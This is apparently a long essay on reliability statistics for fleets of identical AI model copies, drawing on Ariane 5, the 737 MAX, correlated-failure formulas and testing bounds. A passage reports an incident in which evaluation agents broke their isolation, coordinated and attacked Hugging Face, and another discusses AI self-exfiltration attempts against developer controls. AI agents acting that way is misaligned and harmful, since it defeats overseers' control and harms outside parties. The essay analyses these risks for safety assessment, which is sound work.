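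### Ariane 5 and its identical backup

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The rocket carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and the other on standby.

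According to extracts from the board's findings published by Bielefeld University, the backup unit stopped 36.7 seconds into the sequence, when a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in the software. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

The software was practically the same as that on the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The calculation that failed was part of an alignment routine that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running so that both rockets used the same software, and the board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked. They had also found seven variables whose number conversions could overflow, but protected only four. They left the other three, including the one that failed, unprotected because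 they believed that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory, though a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

Ariane 4 therefore flew with the same fault under a different operational profile, in which p(x) was zero or very small for the inputs that trigger the fault. An analyst who counted its flights as trials for Ariane 5 would have estimated a low failure probability from good data, but the estimate would have been useless for Ariane 5.

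The unit was also designed for the wrong kind of failure. Its computer was supposed to shut down after any unexpected error so that the backup could take over. That is sensible when a component breaks at random, because the same component in the backup probably still works. The board found that the Ariane program had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures, and concluded that the shutdown rule had caused the "switch-off of two still healthy critical units of equipment". It recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping. The corrective measures in the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) included this change and tests of the electronics on simulated real trajectories.

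The rocket might have survived if the developers had used a separately written program in the backup, but independently written programs also tend to fail together on difficult inputs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the exposure of a fleet

Ariane's two units received the fatal input at almost the same moment. Copies of a design in separate aircraft receive an input that triggers a shared fault at different times, so their failures can look random.

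The Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in 2017 with software that could push the aircraft's nose down, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2020) reports that a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157. A later congressional inquiry blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration.

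Daniels and Tudor point out that MCAS implemented its requirements correctly. Those requirements led to full nose-down trim when a sensor that measures the angle of the airflow failed. The sensors failed in individual aircraft, as bearings wear out in individual pumps, but MCAS responded the same way in every aircraft.

Whether the crashes count as software failures depends on how failure is defined. Chu and colleagues distinguish a software-centric view, which treats failure as a property of the program alone, from a system-centric view, in which a failure has meaning only within the system the program serves. They warn that defining a program's function narrowly can lead to the conclusion that it never fails. Under such a definition, neither crash would count as an MCAS failure.

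After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive to airlines that identified existing crew procedures for the situation, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing memo (2019). The directive did not mention MCAS, according to Aerospace America (2019). The FAA also made its own estimate of the risk to the fleet, which International Business Times reported as 15 crashes over the jets' lifespan without a fix. The agency judged Boeing's measures sufficient for the aircraft to keep flying in the meantime. It grounded them three days after the second crash.

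That estimate was alarming, but it may have been too low. If the fleet's lifespan were 30 years, 15 crashes would mean an average of one every two years, and about a 19% chance of one in any given five months. That chance should have been lower at the start, when few of the aircraft were in service. A second crash within five months is therefore some evidence that the true rate was higher, though a single event cannot settle the question. The FAA's analysis considered how well crews could handle the situation, so its result presumably depended on assumptions about pilots as well as sensors.

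The estimate also shows how a fleet's experience is evidence and exposure at once. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use the 737 MAX as an example of a safety assessment that was badly wrong, and give a simple formula for allowing for that possibility. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a new system fails at most once in a billion demands. If that claim is wrong, the assessor is sure only that the failure probability is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The upper bound on the chance of failure at the next demand is then

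0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is about 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Improving the claim to one in a trillion would barely change it. Accident-free operation gradually lowers the bound.

Suppose the claim is wrong in a milder way, and an aircraft type crashes once in 100,000 flights. A fleet of 300 aircraft that each make 1,000 flights a year would suffer a crash about every four months. A fleet of ten would take about ten years on average. In either fleet, the fault causes one crash on average before anybody sees it. But if investigators then need five months to recognise the design fault and ground the type, the large fleet can expect 1.25 more crashes in that time and the small one about 0.04. Bishop and colleagues count introducing new systems cautiously in small numbers among the sensible precautions of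 current practice, along with monitoring for near misses, which can reveal a shared fault before it causes an accident.

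## Are a million copies of one AI model a million trials?

Suppose a developer runs a million instances of one model for a day, and 200 of them give an answer that counts as a failure. If these were pumps, an engineer would have a very precise failure rate. The developer may have one too, or may have learned little more than a few instances would have shown, depending on what differed from one instance to the next.

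### What differs between two copies

Five things determine what an instance does: the weights, the instructions and tools, the input, the random sampling of the output, and the hardware and software that serve the model.

The weights are the same in every copy, so they add no variation.

Instructions and tools do vary, but many instances share the same ones. A company that builds a shopping assistant on a model writes one set of instructions, and every instance in that product starts with it. A million instances might run on only a few thousand different sets of instructions.

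The input usually varies most, because users ask for different things. But some inputs repeat. A news event prompts thousands of people to ask the same question, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) spreads among users once somebody publishes it.

Random sampling makes two instances differ even when everything else is the same. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely candidates.

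How the copies are served should hardly matter. A developer may run the same weights on chips that round numbers slightly differently, but it normally aims for the same quality on all of them.

Sampling changes the formula for software failures a little. For an ordinary program, f(x) was always 1 or 0. An AI model may fail on the same input only some of the time, so f(x) becomes q(x), the probability that the model fails when it receives x. Here x includes the instructions and tools as well as the user's message. Then

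probability of failure on demand = Σ p(x) q(x)

where p(x) is still the operational profile. If a tester draws 1,000 inputs from the profile and gives each to a different instance, every result comes from a new draw of x and a new round of sampling. These are very nearly 1,000 independent trials of the model, and the share that fail estimates the sum. If the tester gives one input to 1,000 instances, the result is a precise value of q(x) for that input and almost no information about any other. When q(x) is 0 or 1, the first instance already tells the tester everything the other 999 will do.

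Most models fall between these extremes, and a correlation measures where. Give a randomly chosen input to two copies and record whether each one fails. If the copies don't communicate, the correlation between the two results is

ρ = Var(q) / [q̄(1 − q̄)]

where q̄ is the average of q(x) over the profile and Var(q) is how much q(x) varies from input to input. Take a model that fails on 10% of demands overall. If it always fails on the same tenth of inputs, ρ is 1. If it has a 10% chance of failing on every input, ρ is 0. If it fails half the time on a fifth of inputs and never on the rest, ρ is 0.44.

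### The effective sample size

Correlated observations carry less information than independent ones. If N observations each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use this split to study markets in which AI agents trade. The left-hand term shrinks as the number of agents grows. The right-hand term does not, so it sets a floor that no number of agents can remove. The average of independent observations would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the N correlated ones:

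N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a million observations and a correlation ρ of 0.01, the denominator is 1 + 999,999 × 0.01, or about 10,001, so the million observations are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. As N grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of 1/ρ.

| Correlation | Effective size of 1,000 observations | Effective size of 1 million observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
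| 0.0001 | 909 | 9,901 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between copies' failures makes the estimated failure rate much less precise. If each copy fails on 1% of demands, that correlation means that when one copy fails, the chance that another fails rises from 1% to about 2%. A million such copies estimate the failure rate only about as precisely as a hundred independent observations would. The standard error is then about one percentage point, as large as the rate itself, whereas a million independent observations would reduce it to about 0.01 percentage points.

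The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated. In real use, the correlation is mostly within groups, such as the requests that one automated script sends. If a million requests come in 10,000 groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups, the group size of 100 replaces N in the denominator. The million requests are then worth about 20,000 independent ones, which is still plenty for many purposes. Testers can therefore recover much of the information if they know which requests share a source, but they can't tell how much information they have from the total alone.

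The value of ρ also depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Shared weights are not a problem when estimating one model's failure rate in one profile, because the analyst is testing those weights. Each distinct input is a trial, and 200 failures in a million varied requests would give a rate of 0.02% with a standard error of about 0.0014 percentage points. If the analyst wants to estimate how often AI models in general fail, the shared weights correlate the results, because all million come from a single model sampled from the population.

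In the two-level valve example, a = 1 and b = 99, so two valves from the same maker have a correlation of 1/(a + b + 1), or 1/101. A million demands on one maker's valves therefore provide as much information about the average maker as about 100 demands, each on a different maker's valve. The figure of 100 assumes that we already know how much makers vary, and a million conversations with one AI model cannot show how much models vary.

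### Ten agents that answer the same questions

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measures the correlation between copies directly. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, and the share price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. The method works when the traders make different mistakes. In the experiment, the traders were copies of one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta with about eight billion weights.

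Each trial had 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Ten agents traded in random order for three rounds per question. An agent saw the current price, chose an answer and stated its confidence. It bought shares only if its confidence was higher than the price, and it spent more when the gap was larger. Begin and colleagues recorded which questions each agent got wrong and calculated the correlation between every pair of agents' records.

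The correlation between agents that were trying to answer correctly was 0.696. By the formula, ten such agents are worth 1.38 independent forecasters. The agents were all right or all wrong together far more often than independent agents would have been. In further markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, while a single agent working alone scored 70.2%. Putting the measured correlations into the formula gave 1.41, 1.45, 1.43 and 1.48 effective forecasters. These figures had to stay nearly constant because the correlation did. Accuracy is not calculated from the formula, so it is more independent evidence that extra copies did not help.

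A failure count from the same set-up would lose information in the same way. Ten agents that each answer the same 50 questions produce 500 answers, but with a correlation of 0.7 these give only as much information as about 69 independent answers, compared with 50 from a single agent. Splitting 500 different questions among the ten agents would give close to 500 independent trials for the same amount of computing.

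The headline figure of 0.70 is probably a little high for copies that do not interact. It comes from markets in which some agents were told to bet against the truth and every agent could see a price that other agents had moved. Begin and colleagues also ran agents separately, and the correlation between copies was then 0.59 for Llama, 0.61 for Qwen2.5, 0.68 for GLM-4 and 0.83 for Mistral, all open models of similar size. Even at 0.59, ten copies are worth only about 1.6 independent copies.

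Changing the temperature shows how much random sampling contributes to independence. At a temperature of 0.3, where sampling strongly favours the most likely token, the correlation was 0.85. It fell to 0.65 at 0.7 and to 0.54 at 1.0, with accuracy nearly constant. At 1.5 it was 0.21, but accuracy had dropped from about 70% to 62%, so some of the extra independence came from extra mistakes. Instructing the ten agents to take different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy, which made the ten agents equivalent to about two independent ones.

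Preference training had a larger effect. Developers usually train a new language model on a huge body of text, then on examples of good responses, and then, in preference training, on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Begin and colleagues studied a common method for this last stage, called direct preference optimization, by comparing published models from before and after it. For AllenAI's Tulu 3 models, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the version with 70 billion. In a third pair, from Princeton, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but this is weaker evidence because the earlier model was right only 54% of the time, and answers that are close to guesses have a low correlation anyway.

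Begin and colleagues attribute the rise to preference training, which concentrates a model's answers on the kind that its training data marked as better. Copies that sample separately from this narrower distribution agree more often. In the formula for ρ, q(x) moves towards 0 or 1 on each question. This makes ten copies less likely to catch one another's errors, but it may help testers, because a model that behaves the same way each time on an input has faults that are easier to reproduce, and one run per input is nearly enough.

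It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to frontier models. The largest model tested had 70 billion weights, every question had two possible answers, and all agents in a trial received the same questions. The questions also target misconceptions that models pick up from their training text, which may make copies agree on wrong answers more often than usual. Begin and colleagues did not test tasks that take hours, where one early random choice can send two copies in different directions and the correlation could be much lower. The experiment is good evidence that copies given the same input are far from independent, but 0.70 is not a reliable estimate for other settings.

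### Copies that serving makes different

Copies of a model with identical weights can perform differently. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware and tries to make responses equally good on all of them. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in the serving system made some responses worse while the weights stayed the same.

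Starting on 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers unintentionally increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Customers of the three services used copies of the same weights but had different rates of misrouting.

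A second fault occasionally raised the probability of tokens that rarely belong in a response, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer. A third came from a bug in the software that translates the model's calculations for one type of chip. It appeared only under certain conditions, such as when a particular number of requests were grouped together, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

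An analyst who pooled all requests would have seen what looked like one population with a changing failure rate. Suppose the model failed on 1% of requests from correctly configured servers and on 5% from the wrong ones. The pooled rate would be 1.03% when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers and 1.64% when 16% did. An analyst who did not know about the servers might blame the model or its users, just as the valve analyst missed the difference between makers.

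The misrouted requests were also clustered because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". If one request in a conversation went to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably did too. About 30% of the people who used the company's coding tool in that period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. A hundred requests from one such user therefore gave much less evidence about the serving system than a hundred independent trials would have.

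Anthropic's own tests missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed across platforms, which made the reports look like random variation. Copies in one fleet should therefore count as partially exchangeable at best. An analyst can treat requests as one group if they went through the same serving configuration, which requires a record of the configuration for each request.

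### Copies that influence one another

Unlike pumps in separate plants, AI instances can read and act on text that other instances wrote, so one instance can lead others to fail. They can also fail together without any contact if they all read the same misleading source.

Ross and colleagues tested the effect of a shared source in a simulated market for one asset. They mixed copies of a single model with traders that bought and sold at random. Every round, each agent read the same eight pieces of commentary. When the commentary was neutral, every order moved the price towards the asset's true value. When the commentary instead claimed that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high, the share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only AI traders, the average gap between price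 and true value was five to seven times the baseline, and adding copies widened it.

Each condition had only three runs, and the commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the agents were partly following instructions when they placed the wrong orders. The statistical point still holds. The commentary was a common cause, like the faulty power supply behind two cooling pumps, and counting each wrong order as an independent failure would badly overstate the evidence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure monoculture collapse and lists it separately from failures in which agents reinforce each other's errors.

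In July 2026 a much larger group of instances did affect one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated, to test its models' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attacking agents were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

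In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that before she worked on the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately or that one agent had started several others. The independent-trials model would predict that each agent broke out separately, and that prediction was wrong.

The timing supports the explanation that the agents influenced one another. METR found that about 20% of the agents in contact were taking part in the attack before one agent confirmed a new way into Hugging Face's systems. The share then rose to over 90% within hours. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. But many agents had also received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, which gave them the same reason to look for another way. METR examined only agents that had made contact, so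 it could not compare them with similar agents acting on their own. It also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it warns that these agents were often unreliable.

The experiment is close to one observation for predicting how often such attacks begin. Suppose OpenAI had launched exactly 20,000 agents. Counting 700 failures would give a rate of 3.5%, and if the agents were independent, a repeat of the experiment would usually produce between about 650 and 750 failures. But a repeat in which no agent made contact might produce no attack at all, and one in which contact came earlier might involve thousands of agents. The figure of 700 is useful for showing how large an attack can become once it has started.

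The total number of failures depends strongly on r, the average number of other instances that each failing instance causes to fail. If r is below 1, one initial failure leads on average to 1/(1 − r) failures in total, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the failure can spread until few susceptible instances remain. Testing instances in isolation measures how often failures start but does not estimate r.

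### The chance that at least one of n copies fails

The usual way to go from one copy to many is to suppose that each of n copies has the same probability p of causing a disaster and that they act independently. The chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If copies fail independently, each with a known probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one of a million copies fails is about 63%.

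With copies of one model, p is uncertain, and every copy shares its true value. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a fault that makes one instance in 1,000 cause a disaster, and that otherwise no instance does. The average p is again one in a million. But the chance of at least one disaster among a million copies is now only 0.1%, because it happens only if the fault exists. If the fault exists, the developer should expect about 1,000 disasters. The average is one disaster per million copies in both the independent and shared-fault cases, but the shared fault concentrates the disasters in a rare, very bad outcome.

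In general, when copies are independent apart from a shared, uncertain p, putting the average p into the formula overstates the chance of at least one failure and understates how many copies might fail at once. Influence between copies, however, can cause failures that isolated copies would never have had, so a p measured in isolation may be too low for copies that can communicate.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) reject the formula for another reason in *Safety Cases*, which examines how a developer could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They call it naive to treat the attempts as independent, because developers will react to failed ones. If a company catches one instance trying to copy its own weights to an outside computer, it will watch the other instances more closely or shut them down. Later copies then no longer face the conditions under which the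 analyst measured p.

They work through an extreme policy, in which the developer withdraws every AI system after catching one competent attempt. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. An attempt that neither succeeds nor gets caught leaves things as they were, and another may follow. If the attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

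s / (s + c)

With s at 1% and c at 50%, this is about 2%, however many attempts the copies would have made. If the attempts were independent, 1,000 of them at 1% each would almost certainly include a success. Clymer and colleagues multiply their figure by the chance that any competent attempt occurs at all, which lowers the risk further. They also say the figure could be too low, because an AI system whose attempt goes unnoticed may learn about the developer's controls and do better next time. They therefore suggest allowing the system some failed practice attempts before measuring s.

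The objection holds when attempts come one at a time and the developer can react between them. But Clymer and colleagues discuss a case in which many instances misbehave at once and one succeeds before anyone responds. If 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, take place before the developer can act, the independent formula is correct for those 100 and gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Copies of one model are more likely than unrelated systems to misbehave at the same time, because the same input can trigger all of them.

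The policy also assumes that the reaction works, and OpenAI's first reaction did not. According to Shivam's news report *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. OpenAI took the system they were using offline and rebuilt it in early July. METR adds that several evaluations were paused for a few days while the company investigated. The agents were communicating again by 8 July, a day after testing resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within the week.

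The formula can allow for this. If a reaction fixes the problem only with probability w, the chance of a success before an effective reaction is s / (s + cw). With the same s and c, this chance rises from 2% to about 4% if half of the reactions work, and to about 17% if one in ten does. Using either version of the formula requires a figure for how well developers respond, which can't be obtained by counting failures among copies.

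OpenAI has since promised to escalate incidents sooner and to pause some activity when staff cannot quickly explain a security alert, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Responding faster limits how many attempts the copies can make before anyone intervenes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, cutting the number of attempts from 100 to 10 would lower the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 10%.

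## How much can the record of one unchanged version prove?

Suppose a developer releases a version, leaves it unchanged, and monitors it for a month without finding a serious failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero, even though dividing zero failures by the number of conversations gives zero. A more useful figure is the highest true rate at which finding no serious failures in a month would not be surprising.

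### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the version fails in one conversation. If conversations are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher p would make the clean record even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

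For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the rule gives a bound of 1%, and the exact calculation gives 0.99%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one trial fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

A bound of one failure in a billion conversations therefore requires three billion conversations without a failure. A version that handles 100 million conversations a day reaches that number in 30 days. If one failure occurs during that month, the developer needs about 17 more days without a failure to support the same bound.

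Even with a failure probability of one in a billion, 100 million conversations a day would produce a failure every ten days on average. After any clean record of n trials, if the true rate is at the bound, the next n trials will bring three failures on average. An analyst who starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, should give only about even odds that the next n trials will also be clean.

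### Missed failures, new inputs and short service

The 30-day figure holds only if the developer notices every failure. If the developer notices only a fraction d of them, a clean record bounds pd at 3/n, so the bound on p itself is 3/(nd). Suppose monitoring and user reports catch one failure in a hundred. Three billion clean conversations then support a bound of only one in 10 million, and a bound of one in a billion would take 300 billion conversations, or more than eight years. Some failures are hard to catch because the user never learns of them, such as slightly wrong medical advice or a security hole in code.

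The bound also applies only to the operational profile that produced the record, so it does not cover a jailbreak that first spreads in the fifth week. Correlated failures weaken the bound further because they reduce the effective sample size.

Finally, the version has to stay in service long enough for its record to be useful. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so each of the first three was the newest Opus model for two to four months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Older versions usually remain available for a while, but fewer people use them.

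The table shows how long it takes to establish different bounds at a million conversations a day, as in a large automated test programme, and at 100 million a day, as in public use.

| Bound on failures per conversation | Clean conversations needed | Test programme | Public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 43 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 days | 43 minutes |
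| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 years | 30 days |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 8,200 years | 82 years |

For a version that is replaced after three months, only public use can thus support a bound of one in a billion. Users would bear the risk while the developer collected the evidence, and the developer couldn't make the claim until a third of the version's time as the newest model had passed. Neither method can support a bound of one in a trillion within a version's lifetime.

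### Why engineers gave up on testing for very low rates

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. They usually require critical equipment to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But it is difficult to show that a program meets it.

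They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and consider an observer with no prior belief about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so an observer must see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of another billion. That would take one copy 114,000 years. Fixing faults as testers find them doesn't remove the problem. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini estimated that the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

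Testing more copies at once shortens the wait for a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Its mean time to failure must therefore be about ten billion hours. One copy would take 1.14 million years on average to fail, and a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years to show one failure. Testing 10,000 copies was itself unrealistic, because fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten.

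This part of the argument is weaker for AI models. Ten million instances running continuously would accumulate ten billion hours in 42 days. Butler and Finelli also found an exception that resembles the AI case: a system that rarely receives an input but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough to meet the same requirement. They doubted that many real systems would qualify, because systems that rarely receive inputs usually take longer to process each one, and testers still have to decide whether each answer is correct. An AI developer can easily generate test conversations, but checking the answers is much harder.

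Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than testing. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, must essentially believe in the million hours before testing begins. A good development method might be one reason for that belief. But if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its environment, which may not match reality. Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them, though Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the gain was not dramatic.

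They accept that some complex products are extremely reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for this reliability came from operating very many copies, so it became available only after people depended on the switches.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reassessed their earlier work and judged its basic message still valid. Requirements had become stricter: designers of a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for the whole protection system at Sizewell B. Computers had also become much faster and cheaper, so engineers could simulate far longer tests. Other doubts now mattered more than the number of tests, such as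 whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the "oracle", which decides if an output is correct, could miss failures. AI developers are in much the same position, since they have more trials than any aircraft engineer ever had but are less certain what counts as a failure and whether they would see it.

In the reassessment, Littlewood and Strigini also say they never proposed a fixed limit on software reliability claims, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget for testing. Later authors often cited the 1993 paper for such a limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. When the evidence falls short of a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options: to deploy with limited confidence, not to deploy, or to set a looser requirement at first and defend it openly as an acceptable risk.

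### Starting with some confidence

A prior belief can reduce the amount of testing needed, but assessors rarely have grounds for a complete prior distribution. They may be able to justify one statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some strict target. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior distribution that agrees with that statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after testing.

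Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe the basic version. The developers aim for a failure probability of at most ε, which they call the engineering goal. The assessor needs to show only a looser bound b, and has prior confidence θ that the developers met the goal. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. A system slightly worse than b fails the requirement while having the best chance, among unacceptable systems, of passing the tests. After n independent clean trials, the confidence that the system meets b is

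θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao use a bound of one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of American drivers, and a goal 100 times stricter. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car meets the goal and wants 95% confidence in the bound. Solving the formula for n gives 75.5 million clean miles, whereas the rule of three asks for 300 million. The amount depends heavily on the starting confidence:

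| Prior confidence in the stricter goal | Clean trials for 95% confidence in the bound |
|---|---|
| 95% | None |
| 90% | 75.5 million |
| 75% | 186 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 10% | 519 million |

In the second row, the clean miles only raise the odds that the car is safe enough from 9:1 to 19:1. Most of the final confidence comes from the 90% assumed before the first mile. The method usefully makes this dependence visible, but somebody still has to justify the 90%. For an AI model, that would mean having good reasons, before release, to believe that it fails less than once in ten billion conversations. A pre-release test of a few million conversations could not provide those reasons. They would have to come from understanding how the model works or from the record of an earlier version.

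The conservative calculation can require much more testing than an ordinary one when the assessor has only weak beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider the claim that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to support the claim. If the assessor keeps the uniform prior's probabilities at only two thresholds, one in a million and one in 10,000, and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with them, the requirement rises to 46,861. If the program fails once, the totals become 9,229 and 52,320. With some weaker sets of beliefs, no number of failure-free demands after a failure is enough.

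### Clean tests that lower confidence

All these calculations assume that one trial's outcome doesn't affect the probabilities for the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider an assessor who isn't sure of this. They add one parameter, λ, the probability that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals the overall failure probability x, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes.

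In the extreme case λ = 1, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of n clean trials is 1 − x for any n. A system with a failure probability slightly above 1 in 10,000 has a nearly 0.9999 chance of passing a million tests, or a billion.

Salako and Zhao give the assessor a 5% prior belief that the trials are positively correlated, and again choose the least favourable prior that fits. As trials without a failure accumulate, confidence in the bound rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. If trials are independent, even a very good system should eventually fail, so after enough trials without a failure, the more likely explanation is that the tests could not reveal one, perhaps because they were too easy or because the oracle missed failures.

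Suppose the same assessor moves half of the 10% doubt about the car to the possibility that it is slightly worse than the bound and its trials are perfectly correlated. Confidence after 75.5 million clean miles is then 92% instead of 95%. With more clean miles, it peaks at about 94.5% after some 460 million, then falls to 47% after 30 billion.

That decline is a worst case, not a forecast. Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, and an assessor can test it, for instance by feeding known bad answers to the monitor and checking that it flags them. The decline disappears if the assessor thinks the system may have no faults at all. If an assessor is 70% sure that a simple reactor protection program is perfect and has the same 5% doubt about correlation, confidence levels off at about 93%. It isn't realistic to think a large neural network may be faultless, and Salako and Zhao rule out that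 assumption for self-driving cars because the cars' software relies on imperfect machine learning.

### Forecasting failures from a small test

A count of clean conversations doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Two questions may both get safe answers in a test, even if the model would answer the first dangerously once in a thousand attempts and the second once in a trillion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of that size. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's Claude models.

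The researchers first draw a small set of queries, between 100 and 1,000, from the distribution the model will meet in use. For each query they estimate q(x), the model's probability of failing on that input, which they call the elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, but it takes less computation to choose one specific harmful answer and calculate the model's probability of producing it.

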